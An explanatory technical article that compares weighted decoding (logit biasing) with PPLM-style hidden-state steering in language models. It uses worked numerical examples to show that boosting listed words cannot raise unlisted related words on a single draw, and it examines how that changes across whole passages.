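# Weighted decoding in language models and the words its target list leaves out

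## How a language model chooses words, and two places to steer it

Weighted decoding steers a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, toward a topic or style. It is applied after the model has scored every candidate for the next word and before the software draws one. A user who wants text about space lists some space words and multiplies their probabilities by a fixed factor, without changing the model itself.

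Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) argued in *Plug and Play Language Models* that weighted decoding can favour the words on its target list but cannot bring in related words that are not on it. They proposed changing the model's internal state instead, and reported that this does bring in related words. To follow the argument, one has to know how a model gets from a prompt to a word.

### From a prompt to the next word

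A language model reads the prompt "The children drew a" as a sequence of tokens, and it also writes in tokens. A token is either a whole word or a piece of one. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, warns users that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens.

The model converts the tokens into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and passes them through many layers of computation. The vectors inside the model are called hidden states. The model computes all its scores for the next token from the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. It also stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which stays the same for every prompt. To score a token, the model multiplies the final hidden state and the token's output vector entry by entry and adds up the results. That sum is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive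 or negative.

To show the steps, this example uses invented numbers, with two entries in the hidden state and seven tokens in the vocabulary. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more. If the final hidden state after "The children drew a" is (2, 1) and the output vector for "moon" is (0.5, 1), the logit for "moon" is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

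A function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. With h for the final hidden state, u(w) for the output vector of token w, and z(w) for its logit:

z(w) = h · u(w)

p(w) = e^z(w) / Σᵥ e^z(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary

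| Token | Output vector | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 | 20.09 | 40.6% |
| cat | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 24.6% |
| moon | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 14.9% |
| tree | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 9.1% |
| rocket | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 5.5% |
| planet | (−0.25, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.3% |
| comet | (−0.5, 1) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2.0% |

Dathathri and colleagues write the same step as Softmax(Wo), where W is the table of output vectors and o is the final hidden state. They call o the "logit vector", which can mislead readers because "logits" more commonly means the product Wo.

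The software now draws one token at random in these proportions, so "comet" comes up about one time in fifty. A real vocabulary has many tokens that are each very unlikely but together create a noticeable risk of nonsense, so most systems exclude them before drawing. One common method, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 5, "planet" and "comet" drop out of the example, and "rocket" goes from 5.5% to 5.8% because the rescaling spreads their probability over the five remaining tokens. Dathathri and colleagues used k = 10 for their main results.

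The model adds each chosen token to the prompt and runs the computation again, so a passage of fifty tokens takes fifty rounds. The extended prompt "The children drew a cat", for example, produces a new final hidden state, and therefore new logits and probabilities.

Now suppose the user wants the passage to be about space and picks "moon", "planet" and "comet" as the target list, which research papers call a "bag of words". All three come from the 18-word Space list that Dathathri and colleagues compiled from an online collection of word lists. The full list also includes words such as "galaxy", "orbit", "astronaut" and "meteor", but not "rocket" or "telescope". It has "star" but not "stars", because each entry covers only one exact form. Even a long list will leave out some words that plainly belong to the topic. In this example, the missing word is "rocket", which is related to space and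 available to the model.

### Acting on the output or on the hidden state

Weighted decoding acts on the scores, at the end of the chain. In its simplest form, the user multiplies the probability of every listed word by the same number and rescales. Adding a constant b to the logits of the listed words has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities by e^b and rescaling, because e^(z + b) equals e^b times e^z. For example, raising the logit of "moon" from 2.0 to 4.4 multiplies its entry in the fourth column of the table by about 11.

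Dathathri and colleagues also used a multiplier of eleven when they built a version of weighted decoding to compare with their own method. They applied the boost first and then sampled from the five most probable tokens, so a listed word that started outside the top five could move into it. The size of the multiplier is the control strength, or how strongly the method favors the listed words. Weighted decoding leaves the hidden state at (2, 1) and doesn't change the output vectors.

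More elaborate versions replace the list with a classifier, a small model that estimates how well each candidate fits the wanted style, and multiply the candidate's probability by that estimate. Each token then gets its own multiplier instead of the single fixed boost used in the plain form. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, used this method to make a dialogue system's replies more formal or empathetic.

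Latent-space control acts earlier, on the hidden states. Recent work usually adds a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the text toward some property, and the control strength is the vector's length. Dathathri and colleagues instead computed a new adjustment at every step, using a score for how much probability the listed words have. Both methods alter the hidden states from which the model computes its logits. Every logit is a product with the same final hidden state, so changing that state can change the scores of all seven tokens in the example, including the unlisted ones.

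Weighted decoding is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It takes one addition per listed token at each step and needs no training. When Dathathri and colleagues wrote, the main alternative was to train a model on labelled text. They cite CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on about 50 control codes. The results were good, but its makers had to fix the codes in advance. Tsai and colleagues similarly say that training on labelled examples meant a new model for each style, whereas weighted decoding left the base model unchanged. Weighted decoding also needs only the model's output scores. To edit hidden states, someone has to run the model or persuade whoever runs it to give access to its internals. An outside user can boost listed words if the operator offers a setting for it.

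### Which tools still offer a per-token bias

Fewer commercial interfaces offer that setting in 2026 than one might expect. The best-known version is the logit_bias parameter in Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the user supplies a number from −100 to 100 for each token, and the system adds it to the logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make the token slightly more or less likely, while values near −100 or 100 effectively ban or force it. On its help page, OpenAI suggests a bias of 5 to encourage "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and a smaller one if the word starts to repeat. A bias of 5 multiplies the token's share by about 148.

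The same help page shows how much biasing tokens differs from biasing words. To discourage "time", the user has to enter two tokens, one with a leading space and one without, and the word can still appear capitalized or split into smaller tokens. A target list of 18 words can therefore become a longer list of tokens. If a word takes several tokens, a bias on one of them also affects every other word that contains that token.

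OpenAI's newer models and interfaces offer less support for per-token bias. The reference page for Chat Completions says that parameter support varies by model, particularly for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed logit_bias in 2025 among the parameters that reasoning models do not accept. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer Responses interface for all new projects, although Chat Completions remains available. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for Responses, lists a temperature parameter, which sets how random the choice of each token is, but no per-token bias.

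Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logit_bias as "Ignored", so a request that sets it still succeeds, but the bias has no effect. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1.

People who run a model on their own machines have more freedom. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has logit_bias and top-k settings, and a stricter option that limits sampling to a given set of tokens. The server in llama.cpp, another open-source program, also has a bias setting. A revision titled *server : allow to specify tokens as strings in logit_bias (#5003)* let users enter a token's text instead of looking up its number, which was 15043 for "Hello". An open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) is the surest choice for trying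 weighted decoding today. Such a model also gives access to the hidden states, so the argument from limited access is weaker than it was.

### The bonus in a poetry machine

The version of weighted decoding that Dathathri and colleagues took as their model came from a program that writes verse. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a system that took a topic from the user, chose rhyme words to suit it, and filled in the lines with a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. It used beam search, which keeps several partial poems going at once, extends each by one word, and retains the extensions with the highest scores. With b for a partial poem and w for a candidate word, the score was:

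score(w, b) = score(b) + log P(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

The first term is the score of the poem so far. The second is the logarithm of the probability the network gives the word. The third does the steering, where each f is a feature of the word and each λ is the weight on that feature. The eight features included alliteration, word length, sentiment and the repetition of earlier words. The simplest was a list of words the user wanted. For this feature, f is 1 for a word on the list and 0 for any other, and λ is 5. Words the user wanted to avoid had a weight of −5.

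In the table, "house" has a probability of 40.6% and "moon" 14.9%. Their logarithms are about −0.90 and −1.90, so "house" starts one point ahead. If "moon" is on the list of wanted words, the rule adds 5 to its logarithm, which raises it to 3.10, well above the figure for "house". Adding 5 has the same effect as treating the word as 148 times more probable, a much larger increase than the factor of 11 in the later comparison. Dathathri and colleagues also replaced the beam search with random sampling, because earlier work had found that beam search degraded the text of GPT-2, the OpenAI model they were using.

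For another of its eight features, Hafez generated a list of words related to the topic a user typed in and gave all of them the same bonus. This let Ghazvininejad and colleagues steer from "space" to "rocket" by putting "rocket" on the list before the writing began. Users seem to have liked the effect. After collecting star ratings from 62 completed tasks on a crowdworking site, the team reset the default weights to favour topical words more strongly. But Dathathri and colleagues complained that Hafez could not push toward a topic without a set of keywords.

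### Two readings of one sentence

In discussing their results, they make the general claim that weighted decoding, which controls the output distribution directly, "will not lead to increased probability" for topical words that the list leaves out. By contrast, they say that their own method, which raises the probability of the listed words through the hidden states, also raised the probability of related words off the list. Their example is a passage steered toward science, in which "question" and "philosophers" both appear before "laws", the first word from the Science list. One passage picked from many is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of effect they mean.

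The sentence about weighted decoding can mean two things. The narrow reading concerns the choice of a single word. The text so far is fixed at "The children drew a", where "rocket" has a probability of 5.5%, and the question is whether boosting "moon", "planet" and "comet" can ever raise that probability. The answer depends only on the seven scores and the boosting rule.

On the broad reading the sentence concerns a whole passage. The software writes fifty words with the boost and fifty without, many times over, and someone counts how often "rocket", "telescope" and the like turn up in each set. Here the words already drawn come into play. If the boost puts "moon" into the text, the model computes its next hidden state from a text with "moon" in it, even though nobody has edited a hidden state. "Rocket" may be a good deal more likely after "The children drew a moon and a" than after "The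 children drew a cat and a". For just two draws, with p̃ for probabilities under the boost, the chance that "rocket" comes second is:

P̃(rocket second) = Σᵥ p̃(v) × p̃(rocket | v)

The sum runs over every possible first word v. The boost changes both how likely each first word is and how likely "rocket" is to follow it, and these two effects may work in opposite directions. The boost's effect on a single draw therefore does not determine its effect on the passage.

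It is unclear which reading Dathathri and colleagues intended. "Output distribution" describes a single draw, but they use the sentence to support a finding about whole passages, that human readers judged the text from weighted decoding to be on topic less often. The science passage fits either reading. Its related words come before any listed word, so no listed word already in the text can have prompted them. The remaining explanations are the change made to the hidden states, the opening words of the prompt, and chance.

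## What the arithmetic proves about boosting listed words

A few lines of algebra are enough to check the narrow reading of the claim. Boosting the listed words lowers the probability of every other word, including "rocket", by the same factor.

### The formula for a single draw

Let p(w) be the probability the model gives to token w, and let P be the total probability of all the listed tokens. The user multiplies each listed probability by m, a number greater than 1. The listed tokens now add up to mP, while the rest still add up to 1 − P. The new total is

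mP + (1 − P) = 1 + (m − 1)P

This is more than 1, so the software divides everything by it to get probabilities again. With p̃ for the boosted probabilities:

Listed tokens: p̃(w) = m · p(w) / (1 + (m − 1)P)

Unlisted tokens: p̃(w) = p(w) / (1 + (m − 1)P)

The divisor is greater than 1 whenever the listed tokens have any probability, so every unlisted token becomes less likely. The divisor is also the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide the new probability of "house" by the new probability of "rocket", leaving the old ratio.

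In the seven-word example, "moon", "planet" and "comet" start with 20.3% between them. A multiplier of 11 makes the divisor about 3.03.

| Token | Listed? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | no | 40.6% | 13.4% |
| cat | no | 24.6% | 8.1% |
| moon | yes | 14.9% | 54.2% |
| tree | no | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| rocket | no | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| planet | yes | 3.3% | 12.1% |
| comet | yes | 2.0% | 7.3% |

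"House" is about 7.4 times as likely as "rocket" in both columns. The boost affects "rocket", which belongs to the topic, exactly as it affects "house", "cat" and "tree".

The logits lead to the same result. The boost adds ln m (about 2.4 for m = 11) to each listed logit and leaves "house" and "rocket" at 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so it stays at e^(3 − 1), or about 7.4. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) instead adds a random bias to every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token its own factor and changes the ratio between any two tokens whose factors differ. The proof therefore requires all unlisted words to have the same multiplier, as they do in plain weighted decoding. It no longer applies if a classifier scores every candidate separately.

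Temperature changes the size of the boost. vLLM adds the logit bias before dividing all the logits by the temperature, so a bias of 2.4 multiplies a listed word's weight by about 11 at temperature 1, 31 at 0.7 and 121 at 0.5. Unlisted words still keep the same ratios to one another as they would without the boost at the same temperature.

### How far the list moves

Dathathri and colleagues chose a multiplier of m = 11 (τ = 10 in their notation), and its effect depends on how likely the listed words were before boosting.

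| List's probability before | List's probability after | Share that each unlisted word keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 99% |
| 3% | 25.4% | 76.9% |
| 30% | 82.5% | 25% |

The boost multiplies the odds of drawing a listed word by 11, whatever those odds were, so a list that starts with almost no probability still has very little afterward. After "The capital of France is", the words on a space list might have a combined probability of one in ten thousand, which the boost would raise to about eleven in ten thousand. Giving them an even chance would take a multiplier of 9,999, compared with about 32 for a list that starts at 3%.

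A fixed multiplier strong enough to work where the listed words are unlikely is thus far too strong where they are already likely. In *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) added a constant to the logits of topic words while a model summarised news articles. With constants above 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words. The formula predicts something close to this, since adding 10 multiplies the odds of choosing a listed word by about 22,000, which raises a list's total probability from 0.1% to about 96%.

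The last row of the table matters most for related words that the list leaves out. The listed words are likely to hold 30% of the probability when the text is already about the topic, and "rocket" is then probably a good candidate too. In those places, the boost takes away three quarters of the probability of "rocket".

### The smallest change that gives the list its new total

There are many ways to raise the three listed words from 20.3% to 73.7%. One could take everything from "house" and "cat", for example, and leave "rocket" alone. Equal scaling has a special place among these options because it changes the model's distribution least, by a standard measure called the KL divergence. For an original distribution p and a new one q, it is

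KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) ln(q(w) / p(w))

The KL divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Let Q be the list's new total. The sum then splits into three parts:

1. Q ln(Q/P) + (1 − Q) ln((1 − Q)/(1 − P)), which depends only on the two totals.
2. Q times the KL divergence between the new and old proportions among the listed words.
3. 1 − Q times the KL divergence between the new and old proportions among the unlisted words.

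Once the user chooses Q, the first part is fixed. The other two parts cannot be negative, and both are zero only if the words in each group keep their proportions to one another. For a given Q, only equal scaling within each group keeps those proportions.

The result originated outside language modelling. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) describes it as Jeffrey's rule, which revises probabilities when new evidence changes the total for a group of outcomes. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) proved a version for watermarks in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets a detector recognise a model's text, and one common kind boosts a pseudorandom list of tokens at each step. They set a limit on the KL divergence and looked for the distribution that gives the list the most probability. They found that it comes from adding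 the same constant to every listed logit, unless the limit is loose enough for the list to take all the probability. Their lists are unrelated to meaning, but the proof works for any list.

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026), also about watermarks, gives a formula for the size of the change. In the notation used here, it is Q ln m − ln(1 + (m − 1)P). For m = 11, the change is 0.35 when the listed words start with 3% of the probability and 0.59 when they start with 30%. However large the multiplier, the change stays below −ln P, which is 3.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

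In the seven-word example, equal scaling gives the smallest KL divergence only by a small margin. If we give the list the same 73.7% but hold "rocket" at its original 5.5%, taking the difference from "house", "cat" and "tree" in proportion, the KL divergence rises from 0.659 by 0.027, or about 4%. To protect related words this way, someone has to know which words they are, and the seven probabilities don't contain that information.

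### Banned words and their synonyms

A multiplier of zero bans the listed words. The divisor becomes 1 − P, which is less than 1, so every remaining word gains:

p̃(w) = p(w) / (1 − P)

Suppose that after "She sat down on the" a model gives "couch" a probability of 50% and "sofa" 30%. If the user bans "couch", "sofa" rises to 60%. The ban doubles the probability of all the remaining words, but "sofa" gains the most percentage points because it was the most likely of them. Weighted decoding can therefore raise unlisted related words when it lowers the listed ones, although it raises unrelated words by the same factor.

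Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, derived this formula for machine unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. They warned that suppressing a sensitive word can leave the idea intact, because the word's probability passes to a synonym. In training, the formula holds only if the differences between the other logits stay the same, which they had to assume. Banning a word at the output does not change the other logits, so the formula is exact in that case.

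Multipliers between 0 and 1 discourage a word without excluding it. With m = 0.2, a word at 5% falls to about 1%, but a word at 95% falls only to 79%, because all the other words together started with just 5%. *Antislop* (2025) argues for this kind of leniency, using the example of a user who bans the overused word "tapestry" and then asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The paper's own tool instead goes back when a banned phrase appears and looks for alternatives, but it can let the phrase stand if there are no good ones. At one setting, it suppressed the unwanted phrases in 90% of ordinary writing and still allowed them when the user explicitly asked.

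In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested bans with the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. They used 194 Italian cards and had the models always choose the most probable token, so when a word was banned, the models chose the highest-ranked word that remained. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, banning the forbidden words in advance raised the share of descriptions that obeyed the game's rules from 34% to 98.5%. Most of the remaining failures contained the answer itself, which the ban did not cover.

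People guessed the answer from 38% of the descriptions written under bans, and from 23% of those written when the models were only told to avoid the words. The team suggests that bans pushed the models toward more precise paraphrases, which would fit the arithmetic. The difference is weak evidence, though, because there were only eight annotators and 80 cards.

### When words and tokens do not match

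The proof is about tokens but the claim is about words, which matters when a word is more than one token. Suppose a model writes "spaceship" as "space" followed by "ship", and only "space" is on the list. If "space" has a probability of 2% and "ship" has a probability of 10% after "space", the unboosted chance of "spaceship" is 0.2%. If the listed words have a total probability of 3%, multiplying their probabilities by 11 and renormalizing raises "space" to 16.9%. No listed word is likely to come after "space", so "ship" stays at about 10%. The chance of "spaceship", a related word that is not on the list, rises to about 1.7%, about eight times what it was.

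Words outside the list gain only through shared spelling. "Rocket" shares no token with "space", so it gets no boost. An unrelated word that begins with a boosted token gains as much as a related word that does.

Boosting a word can raise or lower the probability of its inflected forms, depending on how the model tokenizes them. If "planets" is its own token and the user listed only "planet", the boost makes "planets" less likely, along with the other unlisted words. If the model writes it as "planet" plus "s", the boost makes it more likely. To avoid such accidents, Braun and colleagues added stems, dictionary forms, capitalised forms and versions with different spacing for each of their 25 topic words. This raised the number of tokens per word from one or two to between three and five. It also added more short stems, which can begin words that nobody meant to list.

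In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues banned every token that began with a forbidden word's stem or that the stem began with. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an exclamation roughly meaning "what misery". Because "per" and "la" are common Italian function words, the software banned 2,171 tokens, including prepositions, articles and the unrelated word "larghezza" ("width"). The average card banned 469 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000. A second version waited until the model had finished a word and went back only if the word's stem matched a forbidden one.

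Testing the claim therefore requires deciding what counts as a listed word. "Planets" is a related word that the list leaves out if the test matches exact tokens, but it counts as listed if the test groups words by stem. The formula holds for tokens in either case.

### Boosting before or after the cut

If the software also uses top-k sampling, the order of boosting and cutting matters. vLLM boosts first, as Dathathri and colleagues did. *DoubtLess* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, also reweights tokens before discarding any.

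In the seven-word example with k = 5, "rocket" is in the top five with a probability of 5.8% if there is no boost. A multiplier of 11 moves "planet" and "comet" into the top five and pushes "tree" and "rocket" out. The boost alone would have left "rocket" with 1.8%, but the cut to five words reduces that to zero.

If the software cuts words before applying the boost, it removes "planet" and "comet", leaving "moon" as the only listed word to boost. "Rocket" then falls from 5.8% to about 2.3%. A user who wants variety may prefer this order, although it boosts fewer listed words.

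Top-k sampling breaks the constant ratio between unlisted words, because it can remove one and keep another. Boosting still cannot make an unlisted word more likely. If the boost comes first, the five largest boosted values add up to at least as much as the five largest original values, so any unlisted word that remains has its original value divided by a total that is at least as large. If the cut comes first, the original formula applies to the five remaining words.

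Top-p sampling does allow exceptions. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold, such as 95%. Suppose the unlisted tokens "house" and "rocket" have 95% and 1%, and 100 listed tokens share the remaining 4% equally. Without a boost, "house" reaches the threshold alone, so "rocket" is excluded. With a boost of m = 11, "house" drops to 68% and "rocket" to 0.7%, but each listed token still has only 0.3%. "House" no longer reaches the threshold alone, and "rocket" is the second most probable token, so the software can now draw it.

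The example needs a long list of individually unlikely tokens, which is plausible. Braun and colleagues boosted roughly 75 to 125 tokens per topic and used a 95% threshold with a limit of 50 tokens. In the example, the boost still lowers the probability of "rocket" before the cut, as the formula requires. "Rocket" passes the cut because "house" lost enough probability to make room for it.

### Why two steps can reverse the result

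The boost lowers an unlisted word's probability at every step, but it also changes the words that precede that word, so the unlisted word can still become more common.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which "rocket" is again unlisted and each word is one token. At the first step, the list has a probability of 3%. If the first word is a listed one, the list has 10% at the second step and "rocket" has 2%. If it is any other word, the list has 3% again and "rocket" has only 0.1%. Without a boost, the chance that "rocket" comes second is

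0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.001 = 0.00157

With m = 11, the chance that the first word is listed rises to 0.254. The probability of "rocket" at the second step falls in both cases. After a listed word the divisor is 1 + 10 × 0.10 = 2, so 0.02 becomes 0.01. After any other word the divisor is 1.3, so 0.001 becomes 0.00077. Altogether:

0.254 × 0.01 + 0.746 × 0.00077 ≈ 0.0031

The boost made "rocket" about twice as likely overall. It lowered the word's probability in each context, but it also made the context that favours it more than eight times as common. Boosting only the first word would have raised the chance of "rocket" to about 0.0058, because the second step would not have lowered its probability.

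Stronger control does not always help. With the other numbers unchanged, the effect depends on the multiplier as follows:

| Multiplier | Chance that the first word is listed | Chance of "rocket" after a listed word | Overall chance that "rocket" comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boost) | 3.0% | 2.00% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 1.43% | 0.27% |
| 11 | 25.4% | 1.00% | 0.31% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 0.34% | 0.22% |
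| 148 | 82.1% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The benefit peaks at a multiplier of about 13 and becomes a loss above about 89. The last row corresponds to a bias of 5, the value used in both the poetry program and OpenAI's "microwave" example. At that strength, the first word is usually a listed one and so is the second, and "rocket" is less likely than with no boost.

The listed words gain much more throughout. At m = 11, the chance that the second word is listed rises about tenfold, from 3.2% to about 33%, while the chance of "rocket" only doubles. A boosted passage can contain more unlisted related words than it would without boosting and still depend far more on the list.

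With these list probabilities and m = 11, "rocket" gains only if it is more than about 4.1 times as likely after a listed word as after any other. In the example it is 20 times as likely. In real text, the word right after "moon" is more likely to be "and" or a full stop than "rocket", so "moon" will mostly raise the chance of "rocket" several words later. By then the model may have written more listed words, repeated itself or changed the subject.

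The KL result does not carry over to passages either. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied adding the same set of token biases at every step. They asked what the best adjustment would be if a user scored finished passages and wanted higher scores without moving far from the original model. For each token, the best adjustment depends on the scores of the passages likely to follow it. If the score rewarded passages about space, "rocket" should get a boost wherever it tended to lead to such passages, even if nobody had listed it.

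That adjustment changes with the text so far. A fixed bias can match it only if the differences between tokens' adjustments are the same in every context. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the penalty for an imperfect match grows with the square root of the passage's length.

The claim by Dathathri and colleagues is therefore exact for the boosted probabilities of a single token, but the arithmetic does not prove it for passages. Over fifty words, boosting lowers the probability of unlisted words at each step, while the listed words already in the text can make related unlisted words more likely. The net effect depends on the model, the list, the prompt and the control strength, and measuring it requires counting related words that the experimenter has kept off the list.

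## What changing a hidden state does to every word

Weighted decoding scales the probability of every unlisted word by the same factor, whereas changing the hidden state affects each word differently. If the final hidden state moves by Δh, the logit of any word w changes by Δh · u(w), where u(w) is the word's output vector. A change meant to make "moon" and "planet" more likely can therefore also raise the logit of "rocket", depending on the direction of the change and the output vectors learned in training.

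### The PPLM procedure

Dathathri and colleagues' method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), works on a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token so far. The model compares each later token with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. Earlier text can influence later predictions only through these stored vectors, so PPLM edits them without changing the model's weights.

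Before drawing each token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model and adds up the probabilities of the listed words. The objective is the logarithm of this total, log P.
2. It works backward through the network to find the gradient, which is the direction of change in the keys and values that raises log P fastest.
3. It moves the keys and values a short way in that direction, then recalculates and moves them again. Dathathri and colleagues made between 3 and 10 such moves per token, and 3 when they steered with word lists.
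4. It runs the model with the edited keys and values, blends the new probabilities with the original ones, and draws the token.

With H for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the edit, which starts at zero, each move is

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log P / ‖∇log P‖^γ

The step size α is the control strength, usually 0.01 for word lists. The division adjusts for the length of the gradient, and the exponent γ sets the strength of this adjustment. For word lists, the team divided by the greatest gradient length so far in the passage, which makes the edits smaller where a listed word is unlikely to fit. They did this because they wanted a listed word to appear somewhere in the passage rather than at every step.

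Two further devices keep the text fluent. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the edited and original next-word probabilities, which the software includes in the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The second is the blend in step 4. For six of the seven topics it was

p_final(w) ∝ p_edited(w)^0.9 × p_original(w)^0.1

This applies nine tenths of the change in the logits and discards the rest. The team also found that word-list passages read better when it edited only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens.

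Reranking is an optional last stage. The software generates ten passages, discards repetitive ones, and keeps the three in which the listed words score highest. This selection can favour on-topic text without any change to a hidden state, so the team also evaluated PPLM without reranking.

The step size has a narrow useful range. Dathathri and colleagues had the model continue the prompt "The potato" using their Science list at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. At the lowest settings the passage was an ordinary description of a vegetable. At 0.01 it cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discussed electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05 and above it broke down into repetitions of the word "experiment". Stopping the edits after the first 20 tokens greatly reduced such repetition in other samples.

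### The gradient for a single hidden state

PPLM's edits pass through many layers, which makes their effect hard to follow by hand. It is much easier to follow if the software edits only the final hidden state h. The objective is then

log P = log Σ e^(h · u(w)) − log Σ e^(h · u(v))

where the first sum runs over the listed words and the second over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of the second term is the average of all the output vectors, with each word weighted by its probability. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, build their account of steering on this identity. The first term has the same form with only the listed words in it, so

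∇log P = ū_list − ū_all

Here ū_list is the average output vector of the listed words, weighted by their probabilities, and ū_all is the same average over every word. The hidden state moves toward ū_list and away from ū_all.

Write g for this gradient. A small step along g changes the probability of word w at the rate

p(w) × g · (u(w) − ū_all)

A word becomes more probable if its output vector lies further along g than the average output vector does, whether or not the word is on the target list.

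This example uses four words with invented output vectors. The hidden state is (0, 0), so every logit is zero and each word has a probability of 25%. Only "planet" is on the list. The average output vector is (0.625, 0.375), so the gradient is (2, 0) − (0.625, 0.375) = (1.375, −0.375). A step size of 1 moves the hidden state to (1.375, −0.375). The last column shows weighted decoding with a multiplier of about 6.1, which gives "planet" the same final probability as this step.

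| Word | Output vector | New logit | Before | After editing the hidden state | After weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| planet (listed) | (2, 0) | 2.75 | 25% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| astronaut | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.875 | 25% | 27.9% | 11.0% |
| butter | (−1, 1) | −1.75 | 25% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 25% | 4.3% | 11.0% |

"Astronaut" becomes more likely because its output vector points in nearly the same direction as that of "planet", and "butter" and "the" become less likely as a result.

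In the seven-word example about children drawing, the same step raises the total probability of the listed words from 20.3% to 57.0%. It also raises "rocket", which is not on the list, from 5.5% to 18.4%. Weighted decoding that gave the list the same total would cut "rocket" to 3.0%.

Both results depend on the space words having vectors that are close together. If "astronaut" had the vector (−1, 1) instead, its probability would fall along with that of "butter". Editing the hidden state can therefore make an unlisted related word more likely on a single draw, which plain weighted decoding cannot do, but it does not guarantee this.

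PPLM itself differs from this illustration because its edits enter at earlier layers. For small edits, and leaving aside the scaling and the KL penalty, the final hidden state moves by roughly

Δh ≈ α J Jᵀ (ū_list − ū_all)

where J is a matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to changes in the keys and values. The factor J Jᵀ can turn the move away from the simple gradient, so PPLM may favour other unlisted words than the four-word calculation would suggest. Whatever the direction turns out to be, the last stage is the same, and each logit changes by Δh · u(w).

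### The same objective without a hidden state

PPLM's objective contains no information about related words. It is the total probability of the list and nothing else. To see where the related words come from, suppose the software followed the same gradient but changed the logits directly. The gradient for each logit is

Listed words: p(w)/P − p(w)

Unlisted words: −p(w)

The logit of every unlisted word now falls by an amount that depends only on how probable the word was. In the four-word example, "astronaut", "butter" and "the" each have a gradient of −0.25, so their logits fall by the same amount.

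This procedure is close to weighted decoding, but it lowers the probabilities of common unlisted words more than those of rare ones, so a rare word's probability can rise slightly after rescaling. In the seven-word example, a small step would raise the probability of "rocket" a little because "house" and "cat" fall further. It would also raise the probability of "tree", which has nothing to do with space. An unlisted word on the topic does no better than an unrelated word of the same probability.

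The two calculations differ only in that one must compute every logit from a shared hidden state. Related words gain because of that shared state and the arrangement of the output vectors.

### Why the listed words rarely rise alone

In the four-word example, no edit to the hidden state can move only the listed words. For "astronaut", "butter" and "the" to stay equal to one another, a move (a, b) must satisfy 1.5a + 0.5b = 0 and −a + b = 0. The only solution is a = b = 0, which leaves "planet" where it was. No hidden state therefore produces the last column of the table, except at the starting point, where all four words are equal.

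The same problem occurs on a larger scale in real models. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and hidden states of up to 4,096 entries. To copy weighted decoding in the largest of these, a change to the hidden state would have to satisfy about 49,000 equations with 4,096 adjustable numbers. Such a system normally has no solution, so raising the scores of the listed words changes the scores of others too.

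The general form of this limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described it using a table of the logarithms of the true probabilities, with one row per context and one column per word. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows it has. If the hidden state has fewer entries than the rank minus one, the model cannot give the right probabilities for at least one context, however well it is trained.

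How tight this limit is depends on the goal. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to bring the most probable next token arbitrarily close to its correct probability, whatever the vocabulary size. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) consider k equally likely tokens with all others excluded. They find that 2k dimensions are enough for every possible choice of k tokens, so an 18-word list needs only 36. Both proofs let the output vectors be arranged ideally, but anyone steering a finished model has to work with the vectors that training produced.

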